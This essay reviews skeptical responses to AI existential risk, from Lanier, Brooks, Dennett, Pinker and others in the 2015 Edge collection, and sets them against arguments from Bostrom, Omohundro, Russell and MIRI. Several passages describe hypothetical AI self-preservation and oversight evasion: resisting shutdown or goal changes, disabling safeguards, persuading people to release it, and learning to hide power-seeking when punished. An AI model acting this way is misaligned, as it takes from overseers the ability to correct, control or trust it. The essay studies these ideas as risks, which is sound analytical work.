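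This is a good reason to distrust a test that depends on a judge's impression. It doesn't apply to tests with a fixed standard, such as winning a chess game, because nobody's sense of personhood affects the result.

### A religion with a priesthood

Geraci and Proudfoot had compared the hopes of believers in AI with the promises of religions, but Lanier was more interested in who profits. He said that organized religions had often told people to serve a deity when they were really serving its priests, and compared this with telling laborers that the pyramids they are building are for a god. In his view, translators who are told they are "helping the AI" are in the same position, since the money goes to whoever owns the biggest computers. In his 2010 preface, he had already predicted that his own words would enrich the "lords of the computing clouds," a phrase the blogger Jim Nielsen finds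 prescient in *Notes From “You Are Not A Gadget” by Jaron Lanier*.

In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt from the book, Lanier objected to the belief that the singularity is near. He allowed, and even hoped, that humanity might evolve into something more wonderful over thousands or millions of years, but he wrote that the difference between sanity and fanaticism is keeping track of timing. He argued that people who expect the singularity soon may stop designing technology that serves human beings, just as people who expect the Rapture soon may neglect poverty and disease.

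This fits those who look forward to the singularity, but it fits Bostrom and Russell badly, because they wanted engineers to change their designs so that the technology would serve people. Lanier noticed the problem in 2014, when he called the warnings a "silly way of expressing anxiety about where technology is going" but admitted that they were also a call for people to take more control, and so might do some good.

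### The killer drones

Later in the talk, Lanier turned to whether AI could destroy humanity. He imagined a cheap drone that anyone could make on a 3D printer and that could kill a person. Teenagers or terrorists might print large numbers of these drones and kill people at random, or an AI might take over the printers and do the same. Lanier concluded that it makes little difference which happens, because the danger comes from the *actuator*, the part of a machine that acts physically on the world. He thought society should work out how to stop people from doing harm with actuators, and that people in technology preferred fantasies about AI because this political problem was so uncomfortable.

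Lanier's two scenarios are equally bad only because he stipulates that the same drones do the same things in both. MIRI objects that his conclusion is like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence. Intelligence affects which actuators someone can obtain. For example, if guards protect 99 of 100 printers, attackers who pick one at random reach the unguarded one 1% of the time, while a planner able to check all 100 reaches it every time.

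Guarding printers would still help against both kinds of attacker, so Lanier's advice is worth following. But if the convergence thesis is right, a highly capable system would have reason to look for actuators nobody had thought to guard, including people it could pay or persuade.

### Brooks and the Roomba

Brooks told readers to relax, calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years." He thought people who worried had mistaken real progress in deep learning, in which programs learn to recognize patterns from many examples, for progress toward a being with intentions. A program may find a category in videos that matches cats without knowing what distinguishes a cat from a dog, or that both are much more like each other than like a salamander.

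Brooks suggested that the robot with the most intention in the world was perhaps the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner from his former company iRobot. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that has moved and avoids falling down steps. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt in the air flow, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a set level. But it doesn't know that houses or people exist, and it doesn't distinguish a person from any other obstacle.

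Brooks meant this as reassurance, but the Roomba is harmless because it is weak. A machine that treated people as obstacles and could remove them would be close to what Bostrom feared, even if it weren't malevolent.

Robohub's reprint also includes Brooks's list of what a successfully malevolent AI would need. It would have to understand the world directly, have hands or tools that could outdo people's, and understand people well enough to outwit them. He expected each of these to be much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, as birds do. Engineers had only recently managed that, after more than a century of flight. Faster computers helped, but the engineers mainly needed to work out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks thought his list would occupy thousands of scientists and engineers, most likely for centuries. He predicted that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years would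 bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

The requirement for hands is doubtful, since Knight Capital's faulty software did great damage without any. The other two requirements are more reasonable, because a machine that can't model the wider world or predict what people will do has little chance of defeating them.

### Performance, competence and the first step

Two months later, Brooks gave a clearer diagnosis in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks 2015), his answer to Edge's yearly question. He argued that people watch a machine perform a task and credit it with everything a person would need to know to perform it. Chess programs played better than any human, but they couldn't explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options. A program could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed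 toy, but it couldn't tell exactly where the baby was, and it might also have labeled a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby".

Brooks thought that words such as "think" and "intelligence" encourage the error. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called them "suitcase words," because people pack many abilities into each one. Someone who hears that a machine is intelligent in one way then assumes that it has the other abilities.

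This objection concerns a machine's behavior, which people can test, whereas Searle's concerned what goes on inside it. Suppose a program labels 95% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 10% of collages. If one test picture in 1,000 is a collage, the program scores 94.9% overall, and hardly anyone will notice the weakness. A machine with many such weaknesses would not be a superintelligence, however well it did on the test.

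Brooks's examples are now out of date. Software can outline the baby in a photograph, and language models can describe what is wrong with a strange picture. He did write at the time that researchers were already working on the spatial problem and that nobody knew how long it would take.

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and longtime critic of AI, had discussed a related mistake in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The first-step fallacy is the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal. For example, someone extending a pier across an ocean gets closer to the far side with each plank, but can't continue once the water is too deep. An engineer who avoids the error Brooks described, and knows exactly what today's machine can and can't do, may still wrongly assume that more work of the same kind will supply the missing abilities.

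Lanier made a similar point about the claim that scientists will soon understand the brain because their knowledge is growing exponentially. He called it absurd to conclude that you will arrive soon because you are accelerating, when you don't know the distance or the obstacles. The writer Kevin Kelly doubted that AI's abilities were growing exponentially at all. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, his response to Lanier on The Technium, he reports asking AI researchers about this. They could point to exponential growth in computing power and data, but not in the resulting intelligence, partly because nobody had a way to measure it.

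These are strong objections to anyone who treats recent progress as proof that superintelligence is near, but they don't show that superintelligence can't be reached. Brooks's own history of deep learning illustrates this. Deep learning grew out of backpropagation, a learning method that was then 30 years old, and many researchers had been sure it had no future. Brooks wrote that they were wrong, but that it would not have been surprising if they had been right.

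### The remoteness argument and the 95 forecasts

Brooks's essay contains the clearest example of the remoteness argument, which runs:

1. Superintelligence is centuries away, or very improbable.
2. Work on its dangers can do little good until it is much closer.
3. So people should not spend effort on those dangers now.

Brooks devoted almost the whole essay to the first premise. He called worrying about evil AI "an immense waste of time" without arguing separately for the second premise.

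Part of Brooks's evidence was a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which he attributed to MIRI. They analyzed 95 forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' forecasts looked no different from those of nonexperts, and forecasters strongly tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they made the forecast. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing and that most of the guesses had already turned out to be wrong.

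Bostrom cites the same study in *Superintelligence* and suggests why forecasters favor dates about 20 years away. Such a date is near enough to attract attention but far enough away for several breakthroughs to happen first. It may also be about when the forecaster's career will end, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong.

Sotala objected to how Brooks used the study. In a blog comment that MIRI quotes, he found it "slightly curious" that Brooks said nobody knew when human-level AI would come, then in the next paragraph confidently put it too far off to worry about. Sotala thought the study gave people reason not to be very sure either that AI would come soon or that it would take a long time.

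In the same MIRI article, Bensinger adds a comparison with flight. In 1850, someone who knew about all the failed attempts had grounds to doubt that anyone would build an airplane within 60 years, but not to say that airplanes were centuries away. The Wright brothers flew 53 years later. Bensinger admits that hindsight makes the example look better than it is, and that people now might be in the position of someone in 1750.

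Sotala's reply defeats the inference from the study, but Brooks had other evidence. He named abilities that machines lacked and described how slowly engineers had made progress on some of them. That is a legitimate reason to expect a long wait, but a poor basis for a figure as definite as "few hundred years," because nobody could say how long each ability would take. Brooks reported in 2015 that programs labeled images much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. If his best guess was 300 years, and such guesses can easily be wrong by a factor of six, the wait could be 50 years or 1,800.

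The AI researchers in the 2013 survey expected a much shorter wait. Their median date for a 50% chance of machines that could do most people's jobs was 2050, which was 37 years away and outside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspiciously popular. This doesn't refute Brooks, since many forecasters can be wrong together, and a machine might do most people's jobs without having the intentions that he thought malevolence required. But anyone who uses his "few hundred years" as a reason to relax has to explain why the chance by 2050 is close to zero when these researchers put it at 50%.

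### Two hundred years and two hundred and fifty

Bensinger also challenged the second premise, using MIRI's example in which general AI is 200 years away and safe general AI is 250 years away. In that case, people would be able to build general AI for 50 years before they could make it safe.

To avoid that gap, safety researchers have to fit 250 years of work at the present pace into 200 years. How much they must speed up depends on when they begin to do so. If work continues at the present pace until then, the figures are:

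| Years until the speedup begins | Years of safety work left, at the present pace | Years left before general AI | Pace needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 250 | 200 | 1.25 times the present one |
| **100** | 150 | 100 | 1.5 times |
| **150** | 100 | 50 | 2 times |
| **190** | 60 | 10 | 6 times |

Early work can therefore be useful even if the date is distant, and waiting means the work must go faster later. But doubling the pace 150 years from now might not be hard, especially if many more people are working on AI by then. The example better supports the claim that someone must eventually hurry than the claim that the present generation must.

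It also counts a year of safety work as equally useful no matter when someone does it. A defender of Brooks should challenge this assumption. An engineer in 1750 who tried to make airliners safe would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody knew what an airliner would be like. MIRI's best counterexample is cryptography, where researchers have made progress on codes that could withstand quantum computers before anyone has built one that can break the old codes. But those researchers know from mathematics what a quantum computer could do, and nobody has an equally exact description of a superintelligence.

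The 50-year gap is also hypothetical. To show that safety tends to come late, MIRI quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who notes that inventors first concentrate on whether something can work at all, that security costs money without bringing any in, and that it often has to catch up once an invention has proved useful. A late start does limited harm if people have time to catch up, so the case for starting early depends on whether a superintelligence would leave them that time. If it would resist correction, as the convergence thesis suggests, a delay that is normal for other inventions could be fatal.

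### What Lanier, Brooks and Kelly said about goals

Lanier doesn't address either thesis. The AI in his drone story kills people because he stipulates that it does, and he never asks what goal it has or why killing would serve that goal.

Brooks also mostly bypasses the two theses, because he assumes that a dangerous AI would have to be evil, with "an intent to do something" and a grasp of human motives, though neither thesis requires evil. His list of missing abilities is relevant to when convergence would start to matter, since a machine with no model of the wider world can't plan to gain resources in it. But he doesn't use the list to dispute what a more capable machine would do.

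Kelly, by contrast, directly disputed convergence. He thought people would reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. He saw no advantage to an AI in making itself unalterable, and thought it could "just as likely" decide to let anyone change it. MIRI replied that an AI would try to preserve its goals ("goal-content integrity") unless it strongly trusted whoever was making the change to do it better than it could itself.

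MIRI's argument is stronger for a system that plans far ahead for a fixed goal. If a system whose goal is to translate documents accurately lets anyone alter it, someone may turn it into a program that writes advertisements, and it will then translate less. So it is more likely to prevent people from altering it than to let everyone do so. Kelly almost makes the point himself when he observes that people can't easily rewrite their own minds. He takes this as a sign that being easy to alter was a disadvantage in evolution, and suggests that AIs "may need the same self-protection."

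Kelly's argument would be stronger if the system's goal were to do whatever its users currently wanted, because the system would then have a reason to accept their corrections. Whether engineers can reliably build a system with that goal is part of the control problem, which Kelly treated as ordinary engineering.

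## The Edge question of 2015 and Daniel Dennett's answer

In January 2015, two months after publishing Lanier's talk, Brockman, a literary agent and Edge's founder, asked a much larger group about the subject. He had asked the members of his online salon a new question every January since 1998, according to the Long Now Foundation's *edge question 02015* (2015). In an account included in *Edge in the News*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote that Brockman sent the question to about 200 thinkers and posted all the answers on his website. The answers later appeared as a book.

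Brockman introduced the 2015 question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, by saying that old debates about whether computers can "really" think had led to new ones about how to deal with AI. He wrote that AI systems could pose "existential risks" if they became superintelligent, and quoted Hawking's warning about the end of the human race. He then asked whether such machines would have feelings or expect civil rights, and what kind of government they would choose for people. He also asked contributors to leave out science fiction and films.

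Contributors could answer this question properly without giving an opinion of the danger, so an essay that doesn't mention the risk isn't evidence that its author thought the risk was small. Omohundro (2015) reported in *Edge Essay* that contributors wrote without reading one another's essays. They therefore couldn't copy or reply to one another, and some relied on assumptions that others argued against.

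Published counts differ. io9's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gives 182 responses near the top but links to "all 186" at the end, and Edge also gives 186. Open Culture's *187 Big Thinkers Answer the Question* (2015) counts 187 thinkers, while The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think* says that Brockman invited 192. Edge's list has 187 entries but names 192 people, because four entries have two or three authors each. Edge doesn't explain why it counts 186 responses rather than 187. The responses total about 131,500 words, or roughly 700 each, which left little room for detailed argument.

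### What the philosophers wrote about

Edge's list of contributors to *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* identifies ten people as philosophers or connects them with philosophy in some other way. It gives only Bostrom's Oxford posts, but he belongs with them. A simple rule for sorting their essays goes by what each one concludes:

- An essay **dismisses the risk** if it concludes that people should stop worrying about superintelligence, or should worry about something else instead.
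- It **takes the risk seriously** if it concludes that people should work to reduce it.
- Otherwise, it is **about something else**.

The philosophers with university posts included Bostrom, Dennett, Andy Clark, Thomas Metzinger and Raul Saucedo. By this rule, Dennett dismissed the risk, Bostrom took it seriously and the other three wrote about something else. Edge did not make this count, and it omits other philosophers in the collection, such as Hans Halvorson and Steve Fuller.

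Metzinger (2015) argued in *What If They Need To Suffer?* that a machine could suffer only if it was conscious, experienced its states as its own, had states that it represented as bad, and couldn't step back from those states and see them as possibly unreal. He thought people should give moral consideration to any machine that met all four conditions, because together they might be enough for suffering. He also wrote that "high-level cognition is one thing, intrinsic motivation another," which is close to the orthogonality thesis, but he didn't apply it to the danger from superintelligent AI.

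Saucedo and the psychologist June Gruber saw no good evidence that computers think as living things do. When a hiker meets a mountain lion, they argued, the hiker's thoughts and fear are parts of a single process. They may be right about computers, but a machine could still plan well without fear.

Clark is the hardest to classify because he argued against one reason for fearing intelligent machines but didn't conclude that the fear was misplaced. If his essay counts as a dismissal, there are two among the five. Edge also calls the software designer Kai Krause a philosopher. Including him would add another dismissal, since in a passage that MIRI quotes, he finds the idea of a single large machine "overtaking" anything "laughable."

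These counts can't show what philosophers, or leading intellectuals in general, thought in 2015. Brockman chose whom to ask, and he often asked people he knew. The psychologist Alison Gopnik disclosed that Brockman was her agent, and another contributor, Sheizaf Rafaeli, said many of the contributors were Brockman's close friends. People with strong views are also more likely to accept an invitation to write.

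The effect could be large. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 philosophers think the risk is serious, 50 think it is foolish and 900 have no opinion. If half of those with an opinion write essays, but only 5% of those without one do, the collection will contain 50 essays that take a side and 45 that don't. Most philosophers will then seem to have an opinion, although only one in ten does.

### Dennett's urban legend

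Dennett defined the singularity as the moment when AI "surpasses its creators in intelligence and takes over the world." His definition includes the takeover, whereas Chalmers had meant only an intelligence explosion, which might turn out well.

Dennett thought the story of the singularity had two features of an urban legend. It is scientifically plausible, at least in principle, and its punch line, that robots would rule us, makes people shudder. He compared it to the story that anyone who sneezes, belches and farts at the same time will die. He wrote that after decades of hype about AI, one might expect people to take the singularity for a parody, but it had proved remarkably persuasive.

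Dennett's comparison of the singularity to a legend, like Nordmann's account of the story's appeal, fits a true warning as well as a false one. In 1939, the claim that one bomb could destroy a city was plausible in principle and frightening. To show that the singularity is a legend, Dennett would need to give a reason to think it won't happen, and he doesn't.

Dennett then raises a good objection to his own view. Whether the singularity is ten, a hundred or a thousand years away, he asks, isn't it prudent to start planning now, by setting up barricades and watching for signs of catastrophe? He replies that the alarm distracts people from "a more pressing problem," which needs no further breakthroughs in AI. He doesn't argue that planning would be useless, or that the singularity is too remote for planning to be worthwhile, as Brooks would have.

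### Clueless machines with authority

Dennett thought the more pressing problem was that people were handing over control of their affairs to machines that can't think. He considered this insidious because each step makes sense at the time. A calculator is faster and more reliable than pencil and paper, and a navigation system is better than you are at keeping track of your location. Doctors increasingly depended on diagnostic systems, and Dennett expected that if IBM's Watson became better at diagnosis than human experts, doctors would have a moral duty to use its results and would risk a malpractice suit if they overruled it. He thought that law and science might also come to rely on machines, until work by human hands survived only as a craft, like handmade pottery.

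Dennett thought people still wrongly assumed that a machine with impressive results must be an agent much like a human being. He called such a machine "a mindless slave, the latest advance in auto-pilots." Early AI researchers had tried to separate AI, which aimed to get a job done by any method, from "cognitive simulation," which aimed to copy human thinking, including its errors. Recent successes had come mainly from extracting patterns from huge amounts of data, without trying to make the machines understand them.

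Dennett saw nothing wrong with using such machines if people met two conditions. First, they must not credit the machines with more understanding than they have, as users of Eliza, a simple early conversation program, did. Second, they must maintain their own skills, or they will be helpless if the machines shut down. He again gave an internet crash as an example.

To see why both conditions matter, suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients. Of these, 9,500 have common diseases, which the machine diagnoses correctly 95% of the time and the doctors 90%. The other 500 have rare diseases, which the machine diagnoses correctly 20% of the time and the doctors 60%.

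| Who decides | Correct, common diseases | Correct, rare diseases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The doctors, always** | 8,550 | 300 | 8,850 |
| **The machine, always** | 9,025 | 100 | 9,125 |
| **The machine for common diseases, the doctors for rare ones** | 9,025 | 300 | 9,325 |

If the hospital has to choose between the doctors and the machine, it should choose the machine. Letting the doctors decide the rare cases would be better still, but only if the staff can tell which cases the machine handles badly. If the doctors stop practicing and become no better than the machine at rare diseases, the hospital loses the extra 200 correct diagnoses.

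Dennett concludes that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence." This danger is easier to document than the one from superintelligence, because many of the machines already exist. But Dennett again offers no evidence for his claim that worrying about superintelligence takes attention away from the nearer problem. Luciano Floridi made a similar claim that year.

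Dennett's account of how people hand over control also makes superintelligence look more worrying. If it becomes wrong to refuse a machine's advice once the machine is more reliable than people, the reason to obey would be strongest for a system that outperformed people at nearly everything. People might give such a system control one sensible step at a time, without any robot having to seize it, and its goals would then matter a great deal.

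Dennett doesn't discuss those goals, so he addresses neither orthogonality nor convergence. He was describing the systems of 2015 when he called a machine a "mindless slave," so the phrase doesn't imply that no machine could have goals. Since he saw only differences of degree between machines and people, he had little reason to deny that a more capable machine could have a functional goal.

### Counterfeit people

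Dennett was much more alarmed about AI by 2023, when programs could hold convincing conversations. In "The Problem With Counterfeit People," published in *The Atlantic* that May, he warned about programs that pass for human. He compared them to counterfeit money and argued that they could destroy the trust on which democracy depends. He wanted laws with severe penalties against making them or passing them on, and he wanted companies to label their systems' output as artificial.

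This warning develops the first of his two conditions from 2015. People readily credit a machine with understanding, and a program that pretends to be a person exploits this. The harm he describes still comes from what people believe about the machine and what its owners do with it, so Dennett had not adopted Bostrom's argument. However, his warning suggests that a superintelligence would be harder to control. Chalmers had worried that an isolated superintelligence might talk people into releasing it, and people who mistook it for a human, or felt sorry for it, might be easier to persuade.

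### Whether goals need evolution

The collection also contains Brooks's essay on performance and competence and Pinker's on why intelligence need not bring a wish to dominate. S. Abbas Raza, the founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, argued that machines would have no goals of their own at all. Raza (2015), in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned as follows:

1. An AI could threaten humanity only if it had purposes independent of those of its creators.
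2. Only a full process of Darwinian evolution, in which creatures reproduce with variations and natural selection acts on them, can produce such purposes.
3. People might build AI by combining programs for separate tasks or by reproducing the way the brain works. Neither method includes an evolutionary process of this kind.
4. So an AI will have the values that people choose for it, and it won't threaten humanity on its own.

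He added that engineers could easily prevent an AI from changing its most basic instructions, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

Raza accepts something close to orthogonality, since he thinks people could give an AI whatever values they liked. His first premise is the weak one, because Omohundro's chess robot has only the goal its makers gave it, and that goal is enough to make it resist being switched off. Preventing the robot from changing its instructions wouldn't help, because those instructions are the source of the problem. Russell's Midas argument also shows that people can choose a goal and still dislike the result.

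The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel made a similar assumption. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, Pagel (2015) wrote that self-interest belongs to things that "want" to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. Omohundro restated his argument about drives in the same collection, but neither man had seen the other's essay, so Pagel didn't explain why a machine would have to mind being switched off in order to prevent it.

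Raza's second premise is more plausible, because evolution did produce every creature known to have desires. But if engineers reproduced a human brain in enough detail, the copy might inherit the desires evolution gave people. Raza replied that an AI would need very different things from its surroundings, so it would have to evolve desires suited to its own situation. That reply shows only that the inherited desires might suit the machine badly. A copied brain could still want to live even if it didn't know what its new body needed.

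He said that he was not discussing artificial life, which excluded evolution among the machines themselves, and suggested that such evolution would take a geological length of time. It might be much quicker in software. At one generation an hour, 10,000 generations take about 14 months, whereas human beings need about 250,000 years. Speed alone doesn't guarantee that purposes will evolve, but it makes the length of evolutionary history a poor guide to how long that would take.

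*The Selfish Machine*, a later philosophical paper, partly supports Raza. It argues that people can select for traits such as obedience when they decide which AI systems to keep and copy, so even ruthless market competition may not favor selfish machines. But it also accepts that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. Raza's reassurance therefore depends on people controlling which systems get copied.

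### Machines that learn from people

Clark (2015), in *You Are What You Eat*, gave a better reason to doubt that machines would have strange goals. Clark suspected that the more machine-learning systems learned, the more they would think like people. Many people worry that these systems will become alien minds with goals nobody can fathom, because the way they find patterns in huge amounts of data can be opaque even to their own engineers.

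He argued that a machine would need to learn general facts about the world to become generally intelligent, and that the largest source of those facts is the record people leave online. A machine that learned from billions of human words and pictures would probably organize the world much as people do, and it might also learn to apply emotional and ethical labels in roughly the same way. He called this suggestion tentative and a little playful, but he was right about the source, since engineers later trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing.

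Clark's argument is compatible with orthogonality, but it weakens another claim Bostrom needed, that a goal such as calculating pi is easier to build into a machine than human values are. Machines that absorb human values while learning about the world would be less likely to end up with such a goal.

But a machine can know what people value without valuing it. A swindler who targets lonely people has to understand loneliness very well, and he uses that understanding to defraud them. Clark asked whether motivation and emotion depend on having a human body. He answered only that these parts of human life have also left traces in the data. A machine could study those traces without sharing the motivations or emotions behind them.

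Human values would not remove the danger either, since people often seek power over one another. Clark accepted this, writing that machines might turn on people in "all-too-familiar" ways. He hoped people could prevent this by giving the machines due respect and freedom. That might work with a machine that wanted respect, but it could be disastrous with one that wanted something else and used its freedom to get it.

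### Marcus, Bostrom and the wait

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputed only how soon thinking machines would come. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) saw no reason in principle why silicon couldn't think, since "carbon isn't magical," but he objected to the hype. Over five decades, he wrote, machines had advanced exponentially at narrow tasks such as chess and route planning, but little more than linearly toward human-level intelligence. He thought that smartphone assistants were only modestly better than Eliza, and that no machine could yet pass an eighth-grade science exam or write an essay good enough for a first-year college composition class.

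Marcus considered three ways that people might finally succeed:

- They might need only bigger and faster computers, as he took Kurzweil to believe.
- They might need better learning algorithms or more data.
- They might first have to understand what evolution built into the human brain that lets people make sense of the world from so little information.

He bet on the third because large amounts of data had so far produced only systems such as machine translators, which couldn't answer basic questions about the text they had just translated.

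Marcus's examples are now out of date. Language models write passable essays and answer questions about texts they have translated, and engineers built them mainly with more computing power, more data and better learning algorithms. This doesn't show that the models think in Marcus's sense, and they learn from far more text than any child hears. But he was wrong about the tasks he named, because engineers got models to do them without first working out the brain's innate design.

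Marcus doesn't discuss what thinking machines would want or do, so he addresses neither thesis. He doesn't say that such machines would be safe or that nobody should prepare for them. A reader could accept everything he wrote about 2015 and still worry about later decades.

In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) agreed that machines were "very bad at thinking" outside a few narrow domains. He thought there was little information about how long superintelligence would take, so people should spread their estimates over a wide range of dates. He also allowed that the control problem might be easy to solve, or that things might go well without special effort, although recent work suggested that control was harder than people had supposed.

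Bostrom complained that many senior intellectuals were unaware of recent work on superintelligence and tended to reduce a complex new idea to a familiar cliché. Dennett's comparison with an urban legend is open to this complaint, though Bostrom had not seen Dennett's essay when he wrote. Bostrom asked only for more people and money for the "tiny" field studying the control problem, including how to transfer human values to software. Like the hundred thinkers Chalmers had asked for, these researchers would have diverted little attention from the clueless machines that worried Dennett.

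Bostrom argued that starting at once would let researchers begin to make progress and would mean that talented people were already in the field when the nature of the problem became clearer. The second benefit partly addresses the worry that early work is wasted, because people who train on a poorly understood problem can apply their skills once they understand it better. But if superintelligence were a century away, everyone recruited in 2015 would have retired long before then. Recruiting them in 2015 makes the most sense if there is a fair chance of superintelligence within their careers, and Marcus's "anytime soon" is too vague to rule that out.

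## Steven Pinker's argument that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate

Steven Pinker also answered Edge's question, and he dealt more directly than the other skeptics with what intelligent machines would want. In 2008 he had only doubted that a singularity was coming. In his 2015 essay, "Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating," he accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, because he thought that information, computation and feedback could explain what people believe, how they reason and what motivates them. But he called the fear of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy." He argued that people have plenty of time to prepare, that engineers will build in safeguards, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish for power, and that a human villain would need too many things to go right.

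### Plenty of time

Pinker wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been." Brooks had relied on the same pattern, but it doesn't show that the wait will be long. Pinker admitted that experts had also dismissed advances that soon arrived, and replied that other experts had promised advances that never came. This mixed record is a good argument for uncertainty, yet Pinker claimed without qualification that "we have a long time to plan for this."

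Pinker also doubted, on economic grounds, that anyone would ever have enough sustained motivation to build a machine with the full range of human abilities. Inventors of the car didn't have to copy the horse, and a machine that predicts epidemics doesn't need to know how to attract a mate. This is a good reason to expect machines without human appetites, but a weaker reason to expect machines without general intelligence, since a system that could do most office jobs would easily pay for itself. When Pinker discussed the subject with Stuart Russell five years later, in Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020), Russell could point to hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI.

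Pinker thought the danger was closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. The Y2K bug was a software fault that might have made computers fail when the year changed to 2000. Little went wrong, but programmers had spent years correcting the software beforehand, so the comparison supports early safety work at least as well as it supports staying calm.

### The evil genius

Pinker granted that a malevolent person might release a battalion of robots to kill people. But he argued that this person would need a thirst for pointless mass murder and a brilliant technical mind. They would have to recruit a team that was perfectly secret, loyal and competent, and then escape detection, betrayal, blunders and bad luck. Because the probabilities multiply, if there are five such conditions and each has a 1 in 10 chance of holding given the ones before it, the plot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of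 success.

The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on how many people try and on whether technology removes some of the conditions. If 1,000 people try, the chance that one of them succeeds is about 1%. If machines supply the technical skill and replace the team, so that only two conditions remain, each person's chance rises to 1 in 100. Russell described such a change in 2020. A million rifles are useless without a million soldiers, and many more people to feed, train and transport them, but a small group could launch a million autonomous drones because nobody has to supervise each one. Pinker replied that people should compare such weapons with the dumb ones that had killed millions. That comparison is relevant to whether smarter weapons would make war worse, but not to how hard a plot would be to carry out.

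Bostrom's warning doesn't need a villain, so it could be correct even if Pinker is right about this one.

### Orthogonality against the alarm

Pinker's most important argument is that goals are extraneous to intelligence, which he defined as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal." "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. In his view, people who imagine robots deposing their masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributed despots and serial killers to the way natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, not to intelligence. He found it telling that so few prophets of technology imagined AI developing "along female lines," able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

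Pinker's argument accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence doesn't determine goals. He used the name himself in 2020, calling it "a fancy-schmancy way" of referring to Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. Bostrom used the thesis to deny that intelligence would make a machine kind, and Pinker used it to deny that intelligence would make one cruel. Both are right, because the thesis gives no reason to expect either. Each needs a further claim to predict a machine's goals. Bostrom adds that strange goals are easier to build into a machine than human values are, and Pinker adds that engineers will choose the goals and have no reason to choose domination.

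In the same conversation, Pinker suggested that reason might push a machine toward morality. He argued that a being that cares about persuading others and depends on how they treat it can't insist that only its own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you." This might influence a machine that needed people's cooperation, but a superintelligence might be able to get what it wanted without persuading anyone.

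A wish for power could also come from the machine's owners. In an essay that MIRI excerpts, the AI researcher Joscha Bach agreed that the human desire for power comes from primate evolution, not intelligence. But he expected that artificial minds would, at least at first, have the motives of the organizations and people who used them, some of whom want to dominate others.

### "Why would it want to?"

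Pinker asked whether an intelligent system would deliberately disable its safeguards. He answered with another question: "Why would it want to?"

The convergence thesis is an answer to this question, since Omohundro had argued that avoiding being switched off would serve almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's shorter version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

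Even if Pinker is right that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, a machine might still disable its safeguards as a means to some other goal. Similarly, a person with no wish to dominate anyone might disconnect a smoke alarm because it keeps interrupting their cooking.

Pinker's essay doesn't discuss this possibility. By 2020 he knew the argument that an AI would protect itself in order to achieve its goals, and he called it fallacious. He said that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee that stings someone gives up its life for the colony. But an iPhone doesn't predict what will happen to it or choose actions by their results, so the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't apply to it. The bee is a better example because it shows that a creature can put other goals ahead of its own survival, but this is consistent with the thesis. A system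 that valued its survival only as a means would sacrifice itself when that served its goal better and protect itself otherwise.

Pinker also remarked that nobody would buy a phone that whined and refused orders as its battery ran down. He is probably right that the market would eliminate disobedience that customers notice, but it would do less about disobedience that goes unnoticed.

### Safeguards and slow progress

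Pinker thought it "bizarre" to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along. He wrote that this would take only the common sense that went into food processors, table saws and space heaters, not a new moral philosophy. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a superintelligent AI might be able to disable its own safeguards, which a table saw can't do.

Pinker also considered a machine that does harm without wanting to dominate. He described the worry that an AI would be so clever at attaining one of its programmed goals, such as commandeering energy, that it would "run roughshod over the others," such as human safety. This is close to Russell's King Midas problem. Pinker answered that this worry rests on the assumption that AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions. He wrote that progress was "hype-defyingly slow" and that there would be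 time to learn from each small advance, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage."

This answer could hold even if human-level AI arrives soon, but only if machines improve slowly compared with the time it takes to repair them. Suppose engineers need two years to notice, understand and correct a fault. If a more capable generation of machines arrives every ten years, they can do this five times before the next one. If a new generation arrives every six months, four more will have arrived by the time they correct the first fault. Human-level AI could be 200 years away and then improve within months, or it could arrive in ten years and improve gradually. Pinker's screwdriver would be more useful in the second case, even though the AI would arrive much sooner.

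Feedback also works only if people can see the machine's faults and the machine lets them fix those faults. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains how correction might make faults harder to see. Seeking power often produces useful results, which people reward. If people also punish a system when they catch it seeking power, it may learn to hide the behavior.

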